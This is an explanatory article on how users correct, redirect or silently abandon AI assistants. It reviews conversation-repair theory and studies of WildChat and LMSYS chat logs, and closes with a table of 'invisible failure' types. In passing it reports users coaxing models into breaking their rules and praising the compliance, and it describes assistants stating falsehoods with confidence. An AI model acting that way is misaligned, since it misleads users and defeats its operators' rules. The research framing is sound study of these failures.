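# How users steer AI assistants through follow-up messages, silence and gradual changes to the task

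## The ways users correct, constrain and redirect an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program, built on a large language model, that answers written requests and carries out tasks in conversation. Users express much of what they want only in follow-up messages, and some of it they never express. Researchers study these messages, and the silences between them, to learn where assistants misunderstand users. Developers also want them as training material.

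In an invented example, a hydrologist needs a chart for a slide in a conference talk. She attaches a spreadsheet of water levels at five stations along a river and asks an assistant to plot them, but doesn't mention the talk. The assistant makes a line chart with small print, fine gridlines and a legend, which would suit a page in a report. She writes, "Now the same for rainfall." After seeing both charts, she asks for bigger labels. The assistant enlarges them, and she writes, "Still too busy." The assistant deletes two of the five stations. "No, I meant the gridlines," she answers, "put the stations back." She replies to the next version with "Perfect, thanks."

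A *turn* is one message by the user or one reply by the assistant, so her six messages fall on the odd-numbered turns and the request for bigger labels is turn five. Every message of hers after the first is a *follow-up message*. Her opening request is an example of *underspecification* because it leaves out something the assistant needs to satisfy her, which is how far away the audience will sit. She has an *unstated goal* behind the request, meaning a purpose, constraint or preference that a user has but has not written.

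"Now the same for rainfall" is *implicit acceptance*, because she carries on from the reply without judging it. It is also a *task extension*, a follow-up message that builds on, deepens or adds requirements to the earlier task. The request for bigger labels is a task extension too. "Still too busy" is *implicit feedback*, a judgement of the reply that the user conveys through a follow-up message or behaviour rather than a rating button. Even a blunt complaint qualifies, because "implicit" refers to the channel. "No, I meant the gridlines" is a *repair*, a follow-up message that directly corrects a misunderstanding or an error. "Perfect, thanks" is *explicit validation*, because she says the reply is good. If she had responded to the first chart by asking for "a simple picture of the river levels", that would have been a *reformulation*, the earlier request in other words.

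Anything that slows her progress, such as the two vanished stations, is *friction*. A *user simulator* is a language model that plays her part to test or train an assistant. A tester could tell the simulator about the talk and instruct it to keep quiet about it. Researchers who label real chat logs draw some of these distinctions differently.

### Why the first message leaves things out

Users may need several messages to steer an assistant, instead of one careful message at the start, for the same reasons that speakers revise what they say in conversation. Under an old view of language, the principle of least effort, a speaker spends just enough effort to produce a "proper utterance", one that the addressee will understand readily and in full. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives three reasons why people don't talk like that. Speakers are short of time, so they try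 a phrase, find it inadequate and amend it. They make slips. Sometimes they know too little about the listener to design the right phrase. One person who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the partner to confirm the description or suggest a better one.

According to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) describe in *Referring as a collaborative process*, people try to minimize the total effort both parties put into a contribution, from the moment one person starts it until both accept it. A rough first try that the listener helps to fix often takes less total effort than a polished one.

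The same calculation favors a short first message even more strongly in a chat with an assistant. Suppose the hydrologist has ten preferences about her chart and the assistant's default choices satisfy eight. She would have to write out all ten in a complete first message, but only two if she sends a short one and corrects the result. The short message does require some extra reading and waiting, and she might overlook a flaw.

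How well this bargain works depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan analysed media by the burdens they impose, including formulating a message, producing it, waiting, making a mistake and repairing it. In email, a repair that depends on the other person takes a lot of time and effort, so people revise before they send. An assistant that answers in seconds makes repair easy, so users can wait to revise until they have something to look at. An assistant that works for an hour before replying is more like email. Underspecification is therefore roughly what the theory predicts from a sensible user, and it need not be attributed to laziness.

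### Going on as a form of acceptance

The hydrologist's second message contains no judgement of the first chart, but most people would take it as some kind of yes. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) explain why, using a large collection of recorded British conversations. They start from the idea that a sentence adds to what two people share only when both believe the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". So one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

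Clark and Schaefer rank that evidence in five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener continues to pay attention.
2. The listener starts the relevant next contribution.
3. The listener acknowledges the utterance with a nod or an "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for instance with a paraphrase.
5. The listener repeats the words verbatim.

People need stronger evidence of understanding when their purpose is more demanding. Clark and Brennan report that when British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

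But the other party also has to accept each piece of evidence. This doesn't go on forever because people expect weaker evidence at each step, so the chain ends in one of the two weakest kinds, continued attention or a relevant next turn. On this account, successful exchanges normally end with someone moving on without comment, and a user who says nothing about a reply is doing nothing unusual.

This gives only weak support for reading implicit acceptance as approval, because in Clark and Schaefer's model the listener accepts only that the utterance has been understood. When the hydrologist moves on to rainfall, she treats the first chart as a fair reading of "plot these". That doesn't mean the chart will work on a slide, which she may not have thought about yet.

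Acceptance is also provisional. In one of the recorded conversations, a speaker asks who evaluates a property and is told that the surveyor does. The exchange looks successful until the speaker replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market." The two can tell that the question was understood only after the questioner has let an answer stand. Similarly, the hydrologist objects at turn five to labels that she had let pass at turn three.

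The next turn also has to be relevant to count as acceptance. Another speaker in the collection asks for a boy's name, and his partner carries on about other pupils. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the question failed, although the conversation went on. By the same logic, a user who drops the chart and asks for a soup recipe has not accepted the chart by moving on.

How much the user accepts at once also matters. Brennan points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people who write to each other from different places settle larger chunks at a time than people who talk. A chart is a very large chunk. By writing "Now the same for rainfall", the hydrologist accepts the chart type, scale, colours, gridlines and labels all at once, but may have looked at only one or two of them.

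### Repair, and errors that nobody repairs

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, by the sociologists Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), is the classic account of how people fix trouble in talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because speakers also repair talk that contains no mistake, for example when they search for a name, and leave many audible mistakes unrepaired.

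In their recordings, the chances for repair come in a fixed order. The speaker can fix the problem within the same turn or immediately after it. The listener gets the next chance, but mostly just points out the problem ("Huh?", "Who?", "You mean X?") and leaves the speaker to fix it. If the listener's reply shows a misunderstanding, the speaker can still fix it in the third turn. The hydrologist does this when she writes "No, I meant the gridlines", repairing her own vague complaint after the reply shows how the assistant took it. If she had written "the March figure is wrong", she would have been correcting the assistant, which also counts as repair under the definition above.

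People rarely corrected each other outright, and when they did, they often hedged the correction or made it a joke. Schegloff and colleagues' explanation is that a listener who understands a flawed turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to respond to it, and almost always just responds. This is a problem for anyone who counts corrections in chat logs, because the absence of a correction is weak evidence that there was nothing to correct.

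The three tentatively offer one apparent exception, based on limited data. Adults correct children fairly freely, and the same may hold for anyone who is "not-yet-competent" in some domain. The theory allows for people treating an assistant as either a colleague or a learner. They should let most of its errors pass without remark if they treat it as a colleague, but the logs should be full of corrections if they treat it as a learner.

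### Where the comparison with human talk weakens

All of this describes people talking to people. Written chat with an assistant lacks several of the features that Clark and Brennan list for face-to-face talk: the parties don't share a place, see or hear each other, or send signals at the same moment. Chat does keep the order of turns, a record to reread and the chance to edit before sending. But an assistant that receives only text can't see a user frown halfway through an explanation, or tell whether a silent user is studying the chart or has left. It therefore can't observe continued attention, the weakest evidence of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's ladder.

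People can acknowledge an answer in words when they can't show that they have understood it. In an analysis that Clark and Schaefer cite, speakers followed an answer with an explicit acknowledgement 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone. I doubt that this trend carries over to typed chat, because an "mm" on the telephone takes almost no effort, while in a chat it takes a whole message and sets off another reply.

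Courtesy is the other difference. Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" to describe a pattern in talk, not people's motives, but they also note that people tend to hear a correction as a disagreement. Disagreeing can strain a friendship, but users don't have to stay on good terms with a chatbot, so they can be blunt or close the window halfway through the task. That ought to produce both more corrections and more silent exits than human talk does, though it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger. Researchers have had to ask users how much they leave unwritten.

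The word "collaborative" in the principle of least collaborative effort also fits less well. The user only has to wait, and perhaps pay, for the assistant's work, and so has good reason to push work onto it. A human listener who doesn't understand says "pardon?", but an assistant that produces a chart for every request appears to have understood even when it has guessed.

### What search engines and voice assistants made of the same signals

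Search engines faced this problem long before chatbots, because searchers seldom rate their results, and engineers first relied on clicks. In *Beyond Clicks*, Awadallah, Shi and colleagues (2013) observed that users may be satisfied without clicking or dissatisfied after clicking, so they turned to how similar the next query is to the last one and how soon it comes. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) applies a rule of this kind, counting a similar query within about five minutes, or a click followed by a quick return, as dissatisfaction.

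Rewording a query tends to help. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, human judges compared the top results of two queries in a chain, and when they had a strict preference, they favoured the later query 70% of the time. But people can also enter a new query after a successful one. *Learning to Personalize for Web Search Sessions* (2020) describes searchers who find what they need on one aspect of a question, then reformulate to explore the next.

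Leaving is just as ambiguous. Search companies at first treated an abandoned query as a bad sign. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, studied searchers who leave because the results page has already answered them. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, explain that this category grew more important as search engines moved towards showing answers directly. A chatbot's reply is nearly always a direct answer, so a user who leaves after it may be pleased or fed up.

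In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2020) listed ways people show that the voice assistant Alexa has failed them: they stop it, talk over it, abandon the exchange, begin with "no" or "I said", or rephrase. The team used the rephrasings to retrain the part of the system that interprets requests. They assumed that if a request fails and the user rewords it successfully in the same session, the interpretation of the second request was also the right one for the first. They collected more than eight million pairs of failed requests and successful rewordings from live traffic.

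The gain was modest. Annotators looked at 2,000 requests that the old and new systems interpreted differently. They preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and called most of the rest ties. The detectors for dissatisfaction and rephrasing were imperfect, with F1 scores a little over 0.70 (F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). A user's displeasure shows that something went wrong but often reveals little about the cause. When annotators examined a sample of the failures that the system had flagged, they traced 14.3% to a misinterpreted request, 29.8% to misheard speech and 24.8% to a poor response despite a correct interpretation. They couldn't determine the cause of the other 31.1%.

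In one of the successes Park and colleagues report, a user asks Alexa for the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa answers that there are no missions near Long Beach. The user then asks about San Diego and gets a forecast. The retrained system interprets the original question as a request for San Diego's weather. That does little harm here, since Mission Beach is a neighbourhood of San Diego, but the user may have settled for the city-wide forecast. If a rule treats a successful rewording as the meaning of the failed request, the training data will sometimes record a compromise as what the user originally meant.

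Later work also tried to identify why users were dissatisfied. In *Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, Mahato, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that finds conversations in which users were dissatisfied with a smartphone assistant, and a second stage that sorts those conversations by cause. Task completion rose from 83.1% to 92.6% between June 2022 and March 2024, though this comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those 21 months.

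Users' behavior can also change after an unhelpful response. At Apple, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, sampled one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users and had people label the assistant's response as helpful or unhelpful. They then compared users with similar devices, requests and habits. An unhelpful response lowered the probability that the user had come back. The drop was largest about 24 hours later, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer significant after roughly a week. This result is observational and depends on the researchers having measured everything that affects both helpfulness and return.

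Xiu and colleagues also followed a second sample of 5,000 users for six months. They measured the perplexity of each request, a score for how unusual its wording is to a simple language model. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, and "How tall will the snow get tonight" scores 27.6. In their first month, new users' requests scored 30% higher than those of existing users, and then the gap gradually closed. Some new users had learned to keep to requests and wording the assistant could handle. Others had stopped using it, and their requests had averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The study doesn't establish how much each of these contributed to the convergence. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on high-perplexity requests as on low-perplexity ones, so the requests that best revealed its limits became less common.

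This flatters any survey of current users. Let *s* be the true share of satisfied users and *d* the amount by which dissatisfaction lowers the chance of returning. If the total number of active users stays steady, the survey overstates *s* by

*sd*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 60% and *d* is 0.3, the survey result is 68%. Xiu and colleagues chose that value of *d* as an illustration, and it is about ten times the effect they measured for a single bad response. With the measured effect, the error is less than one percentage point. A *d* of 0.3 would require the effects of users' bad experiences to accumulate. The loss of unusual requests doesn't depend on this calculation, and surveying the remaining users would not recover those requests.

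### A late requirement has more than one explanation

If the hydrologist's spreadsheet was called "conference_slides_data", the assistant had a clue in her first message that the chart was for a talk, and a good human helper would probably have used it when choosing the labels. If the file had a neutral name, nobody could have inferred from the request that people at the back of a hall would have to read the chart. But the hydrologist knew this, and a short question would have revealed it.

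Perhaps the user had never thought about the chart's labels until she saw them. *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017) reports similar behavior in people looking for pictures to put in a poster. They have to try different styles until the poster looks right, and they reformulate their searches more often than people who are browsing for fun. If so, she might not have had an answer if the assistant had asked about labels at the start, and she found out what she wanted by seeing the first chart with its small print.

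When a user adds a requirement at turn five, the log contains the same words whether the assistant could have inferred the requirement, the assistant could have asked about it, or the user had only just realized they wanted it.

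## Public chat logs: how often users correct, rephrase and add requirements

Counting corrections in a chat log requires interpreting each message. Several research teams have done this with two large public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They agree that users seldom praise an assistant. Users who react to a reply mostly say that it fell short, but the teams' highest estimate of how often users react at all is several times their lowest.

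### The people and the models in the logs

WildChat contains about 840,000 public conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share what they wrote in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers.

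*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M users as people testing models, with shorter conversations and more odd or ill-defined tasks, while WildChat is closer to everyday use. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 22,000 WildChat users in 166 countries wanted help with writing in English. A quarter of their sessions came from the United States, 10% from Britain and 9% from Russia. Neither corpus is a fair sample of people who use assistants, and people with confidential work had good reason to avoid both.

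The assistants are also old. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, was used in 54% of the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues analyzed. Assistants in late 2026 are far more capable, so the error rates in these logs are out of date, though the ways people correct an assistant may have changed less.

Most conversations in public chat logs contain no follow-up message. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, only about a third go beyond a single question and answer. The findings below cover only conversations with follow-ups.

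### Three ways to label the same conversation

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, label user feedback with one positive category and four negative ones. The negative categories apply when a user repeats or rephrases a request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or "asks for clarification". The name of the last category is misleading, because it covers a user who asks for something the reply should already have contained, as in "Can you provide a code solution for this?"

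In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) apply seven labels to both sides of the conversation. Acknowledgements and "follow-ups" move the conversation forward, and "next turn" covers any other move the other party would expect. Clarifications resolve uncertainty, overresponses give more than the other party asked for, and repairs and reformulations deal with a failure. The "follow-up" label is much narrower than the usual sense of a follow-up message. It covers messages that build on the last reply by asking for more, such as "Can you make it longer?", so it is roughly a task extension.

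*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses eighteen labels for users' messages, and one message can carry several. Nine are for satisfaction: gratitude, learning, compliance, praise, personal details, humor, acknowledgement, positive closure and "getting there". The other nine are for dissatisfaction: negative feedback (open annoyance), revision, factual mistakes, expectations that the assistant can't meet, questions from the assistant that the user leaves unanswered, requests that the reply ignored, a drop in quality, too little detail and an unsuitable style. GPT-4 drew up an earlier version of this list from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, so the labels have some basis in users' own judgements.

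Applied to the hydrologist's five follow-up messages, the published definitions give roughly these labels:

| Her message | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Shaikh and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Now the same for rainfall" | No feedback | Follow-up | None |
| Request for bigger labels | Asks for clarification (negative) | Follow-up | Revision (dissatisfied) |
| "Still too busy" | Points out error, no correction | Repair | Negative feedback |
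| "No, I meant the gridlines, put the stations back" | Points out error and corrects it | Repair | Revision |
| "Perfect, thanks" | Positive feedback | Acknowledgement | Praise, gratitude |

The thanks and the two complaints each get the same rating in every column. The request for bigger labels is a bad sign in two of the columns but a good sign in the middle one, because Shaikh and colleagues reason that people build on a reply only when they have understood it.

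Even within one labelling scheme, it can be unclear which category a message belongs to. In a conversation that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, a user asks a model how it works, gets a general answer, and then writes "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their software labelled this as a request for something missing from the answer, while the human annotator treated it as a new question. The team acknowledges that both readings make sense.

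### How much feedback users give

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started by reading the first 300 conversations with follow-up messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After removing offensive and non-English ones they had 223, and 77 of these contained feedback, 101 cases in all. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases and asked for something missing in 24. They pointed out an error with a correction in 18 cases and without one in 13. Only nine cases were positive. A second annotator went through part of the sample, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether a message was feedback. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.)

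To study how feedback develops over a whole conversation, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation. Two of them independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message was feedback, 0.74 when they separated positive from negative feedback, and 0.60 with all the finer labels. They conclude that feedback makes up more than half of users' later messages. They number only user messages, so their second turn is the user's second message, which would be turn three if the assistant's replies were counted.

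| User's message | Feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Feedback in WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |
| All | 106 of 148 (72%) | 165 of 179 (92%) |

These counts would support a much stronger claim than "more than half" if they came from a large random sample. The LMSYS half isn't random, because Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so nearly all of them were bound to contain some. The WildChat conversations were drawn at random, but there are only 34, and a few long ones must supply most of the 86 messages in the "fifth or later" row.

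The same table also lists 227 messages for LMSYS and 206 for WildChat, but its columns sum to 148 and 179. Including the opening messages brings the sums to 222 and 213, which are close to the listed totals but still don't match them.

The paper's appendix, which reports how well automatic detectors did on these labels, contains a larger discrepancy. One set of scores exactly fits 296 messages, of which 61 have negative feedback, 7 have positive feedback and 228 have none, giving a feedback rate of 23%. Another set of scores, for what should be the same labels, implies 67%. I would therefore not rely on "more than half". The finding that praise is rare looks much safer, since 7 of the 68 messages with feedback are positive, close to the 9 out of 101 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand.

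Labelling conversations by hand is slow, so all the larger counts rely on a language model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt with worked examples. When it flagged a message as feedback, it was right 61% of the time (precision), and it found 36% of the feedback that human annotators had marked (recall).

With the precision and recall, a raw count is easy to correct:

true number ≈ number flagged × precision / recall.

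For this detector the factor is about 1.7, so it misses more cases than it wrongly flags. The detector that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built wrongly flags more cases than it misses. In their hand-labelled sample, it flagged 134 cases, 58 of them correctly, while the annotator found 101. They ran it on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 cases of feedback. If its error rates were the same across the full dataset, the true number is about 131,000, and fewer than half of the extracted cases are real.

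But the correction is only as reliable as the hand labels it is based on. Liu and colleagues also tried the older team's prompt, though on a different model, and it flagged only about a third as many messages as their annotators had. So the same prompt flags too many messages by one team's standard and far too few by the other's.

The effect is plain in WildChat, where three teams have estimates:

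- Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 label 148,715 conversations with follow-up messages. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. They report that about 12.8% contain feedback, but this adds the two numbers and so counts a conversation with both kinds twice.
- The detector of Don-Yehiya and colleagues flagged 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations, or 49%.
- Of the 34 conversations that Liu and colleagues read, at least 30 contain feedback, or 88%, because 30 have it in the second user message alone.

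The small sample of 34 cannot alone explain a gap between 13% and 88%. Most of the gap must come from differences in what each team, or its model, counted as feedback. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human experts about dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50, against 0.69 for satisfaction), which Shi and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement among the experts themselves.

The experts also noted why they had marked each message. Dissatisfied users mostly wanted a revision or pointed out a factual error, and less often complained about style. The "revision" label covers both users who ask the assistant to change its reply and users who keep asking similar questions.

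Detection errors can distort comparisons as well as totals. Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect 1,000 user requests per corpus that had led to positive feedback, and compared them with random requests. The praised requests were slightly more toxic. In LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also the least specific and least demanding, and many came from users who were coaxing a model into breaking its rules and thanked it when it did. This is a good reason to be wary of explicit validation as a sign of quality. However, the "praised" group probably contains many requests that nobody praised, because only about a quarter of the messages the detector marked as positive in the fully labelled conversations were actually positive.

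In the same analysis, fewer than 3% of the replies were refusals, and the share hardly differed between replies that drew complaints and those that didn't, so users were mostly objecting to what the assistant produced rather than to refusals.

### Who asks the questions

Shaikh and colleagues labelled the assistants' replies as well as the users' messages, so they could see whether the user or the assistant resolved a misunderstanding. They used one English conversation per user from WildChat and 13,100 conversations from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant. They compared these with 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a crowdsourced collection in which a person plays the assistant.

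The study reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, while the assistants did so in 2%. People playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so by this measure the models clarified about as often as humans in the same role.

The human assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 5% of their turns, compared with 45% for the models. They also asked far more questions that moved the task along. Users of the models produced 15.6 times as many "follow-ups" as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ produced only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

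An assistant can give an overresponse instead of asking a question. If it doesn't know whether a chart is for a slide or a page, for example, it can draw both and let the user pick. This saves the user a round of waiting but gives them more to read, which may well be worthwhile for a chart but probably isn't for a ten-page report.

Users corrected the models more often than they corrected people. Shaikh and colleagues label 18% of user messages to the models as repairs and 5% as reformulations, compared with 3% and 4% in MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human. Schegloff and colleagues suggested that people correct freely when they think the other party is still learning, and these numbers give that some support. But the tasks differ, and the human assistants may have made fewer mistakes.

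The figures of 18% and 5% may also be the wrong way round. The team reports that in 10.7% of WildChat sessions, the user opens by repairing or rewording an instruction from an earlier session within the previous 30 minutes. It says this exceeds the rate of repair within a conversation, which would be true if that rate were 5% but not if it were 18%. Swapping the figures would fit the hand count by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which rewording was the most common kind of feedback. Either way, GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and the team checked it on 108 messages that included only ten repairs and eleven reformulations.

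Early failures predict later ones. In WildChat, the probability that a user's message deals with a failure rises from 12% to 30% if the user's previous message also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, it rises from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding.

It is equally possible that some conversations are hard from start to finish. Suppose that in 40% of conversations every message has a 30% chance of being a repair or a reformulation, regardless of what came before, and that in the other 60% this never happens. The overall rate is then 12%, and the rate after an earlier failure is 30%. These rates match WildChat's, even though no failure in the example causes another. The team also found that good signs run in streaks (32% rises to 47% in WildChat), which a mixture of easy and hard conversations would also produce. The pattern is useful to an assistant either way,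 because a user who has just corrected it is more likely to do so again. But a better reply to the first complaint would prevent later ones only if one failure helps cause the next.

Most opening requests give an assistant little warning of trouble ahead, though some are obviously incomplete, such as a block of code with no instruction. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of message that user would send next. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, given only a few examples, scored 0.51. We would expect such low scores if users often leave out details that can't be inferred from the request, like the hydrologist's lecture hall.

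The team built a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages taken from the requests that the predictor got right with the most confidence. To pass an item, an assistant must ask for clarification if the user in the original chat later had to sort out a problem, ask a follow-up question if the user later built on the answer, and do neither if the user did neither. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about a quarter of the items, which is worse than guessing. They almost always answered straight away, so they passed nearly all the items that needed no question and almost none of the others. Llama 3.1 8B passed 54% when it was given the predictor's output on which kind of question to ask.

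The test rewards asking a follow-up question even where answering may serve the user better. One item is a request to write a heading for a digital marketing agency. An assistant that offered ten headings without asking a question would fail this item, though the user might well be happy to choose one and leave.

### What writers ask for next

Mysore and colleagues studied what users do with a draft. They used about 68,000 English writing sessions from WildChat and 250,000 from Bing Copilot, recorded between April and October 2024, each with at least one follow-up message. Sessions had two follow-up messages on average. GPT-4o sorted these messages into eleven types, and two annotators who checked a sample judged 79% of the labels correct for Bing Copilot and 85% for WildChat.

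Six types were common, each appearing in roughly 18 to 30% of sessions: restating the request, elaborating on it, asking a question about the draft, asking for more outputs, changing the style and adding content. Open praise, open complaint and simple courtesies each appeared in only 1 to 5% of sessions. The other studies also found few positive cases.

The team then looked for types that tend to occur together, using principal component analysis, which replaces the original measurements with a smaller set of combined ones. Seven components accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation between sessions, and Mysore and colleagues take this as evidence that a small group of behaviors explains most of what users do. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because eleven types can give only eleven components, and seven of them would account for 64% of the variation even if all were equally important.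 Most of the seven components also correspond to just one type each. Users mostly did one sort of thing per session, and the first component in both services was restating the request.

The link with the purpose of the writing is more informative. These patterns held in both services:

| Purpose | Typical follow-up |
| --- | --- |
| Names, titles, email subject lines | Asks for more outputs, to get ideas |
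| Scripts and fictional characters | Asks for more outputs, to build a long text in stages |
| Professional documents, technical texts, summaries | Asks questions about the subject or about what is customary |
| Professional documents, messages, stories | Adds content |
| Improving a text, messages, summaries, online posts | Changes the style to suit the reader |

A seller of handmade shoes, for example, asked for an eye-catching subject line for a sales email and then for ten more. Another user asked for a document reviewing an intern's three months at City Hall, then asked what else to put under "areas of improvement". No link between purpose and either restating or elaborating held in both services.

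These links are statistically significant, but with so many sessions even a slight tendency would be, so they may not predict much. The models that predict a type of follow-up from the purpose were right 61 to 84% of the time, which the team compares with 50% for a random guess. But by the team's cut-off, each of the combined behaviors was present in only 15 to 20% of sessions. Unless the team balanced the data first, always answering "no" would have been right at least 80% of the time.

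The row on added content reveals the most about unstated goals. Two of the researchers read up to 300 conversations for each pairing and found that users overwhelmingly added things that only they were likely to know, such as their skills for a cover letter or a personal story for a speech. Even a very capable assistant could not have inferred these details from the request, but it could have asked for them or left a marked gap. An assistant can sometimes make a good guess about style, because some requests make the intended reader clear. Users who want a title may not know what they are looking for until they have seen several, so a list of options helps them more than a question.

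The researchers had no contact with the users, so these motives are their own reading of the text.

### A complaint or a next step

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a user who has received a chart and writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" They take this as a sign that the first reply did not fully satisfy the request. Shaikh and colleagues' definitions would make it a "follow-up", which is a sign that the conversation is going well. Yet when Liu and colleagues match the two schemes, they don't count those "follow-ups" as feedback. Mysore and colleagues would classify the message as added content, without considering whether the user was satisfied.

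The log doesn't show which of them is right. The user may have expected a labelled axis and been annoyed that it was missing, or may have been pleased with the chart and started on the finishing touches. A reader of the log can argue that the first chart was faulty because charts normally have labelled axes. That is a judgement about the chart, and it is possible only where there is a convention. There is no convention for how large the labels on the hydrologist's chart should be, because the right size depends on a talk she never mentioned.

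Politeness makes it even harder to tell a correction from a new requirement, since an irritated user and a contented one can both write "could you". What happens next doesn't help much either, because if the assistant adds the requested label and the user moves on, the request could still have been either one.

This uncertainty affects the messages that matter most for understanding unstated goals. A repair such as "I meant JavaScript, not Python" is easy to label, but it often corrects how the assistant interpreted something the user had already said. Users tend to reveal previously unstated preferences by calmly adding a request after the assistant has finished its reply, and one team counts these messages as failures while another counts them as progress.

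## Public chat logs: failures that users never mention

Counts of corrections and complaints cover only what users write. If the hydrologist had thanked the assistant for the first chart, then discovered at the conference that nobody past the third row could read it, the log would still show a satisfied user. To find a failure that the user didn't mention, someone has to work out what the user wanted, compare it with what the assistant delivered, and check whether the user reacted to the difference. That can take a lot of research when the conversation is about unfamiliar code or an obscure TV series, so researchers give the job to language models.

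*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the largest such study, analyzed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model used as the judge, found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the failure was "invisible", meaning the user didn't react to it. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the assistant or restating the request. In the other 9%, which the study calls "mixed", the user reacted to some failures but not to others.

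### How the models label a conversation

The labelling has two stages. First, three models separately tag each conversation, turn by turn, with up to 63 signals, such as "intent missed" or "user expresses frustration". Opus 4.6 then gets a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, and decides whether there was a failure and whether the user reacted. The first-stage models therefore have to guess what the user wanted when they tag a reply as "intent missed". The hydrologist's unreadable chart would probably not be tagged, because nothing in her messages suggests a lecture hall.

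Potts and Sudhof chose this procedure because it made the models agree more. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 10,000 conversations from the tag reports, their agreement (kappa) on the kind of failure was 0.84, compared with 0.62 when they read the conversations directly. But two judges who read the same report have less to disagree about. Agreement on the tags is a better test, because the models assigned them independently. The average kappa was 0.47 for tags about the assistant and 0.58 for tags about the user.

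The two researchers each read 100 conversations, guided by labels from an older Claude model, to decide on the types of failure. They then supervised Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while the models refined the guidelines on 1,000 conversations. They don't report how well the final labels match human labels, and they couldn't check the labels with WildChat's users, who are anonymous.

### Eight types of invisible failure

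A conversation can show several of the study's eight types at once. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and doesn't say so | The chart omits a station, and the hydrologist never writes again |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible reply serves a different goal, and nobody objects | She asks which station floods most often and gets the one with the highest average level |
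| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | It calls the March peak a record, and she puts that on her slide |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the original goal | She wants a caption, and the replies turn into an essay on dams |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking, and the output barely changes | She asks three times for fainter gridlines and gets the same chart |
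| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses itself without acknowledging it | It names station 2 as the highest, and later station 4 |
| Partial recovery | Someone spots an error, but the fix is incomplete | It restores one of two missing stations, and she makes do |
| Mystery failure | The goal goes unmet, and no other type explains why | The chart has everything she asked for, but the judge still considers it useless to her |

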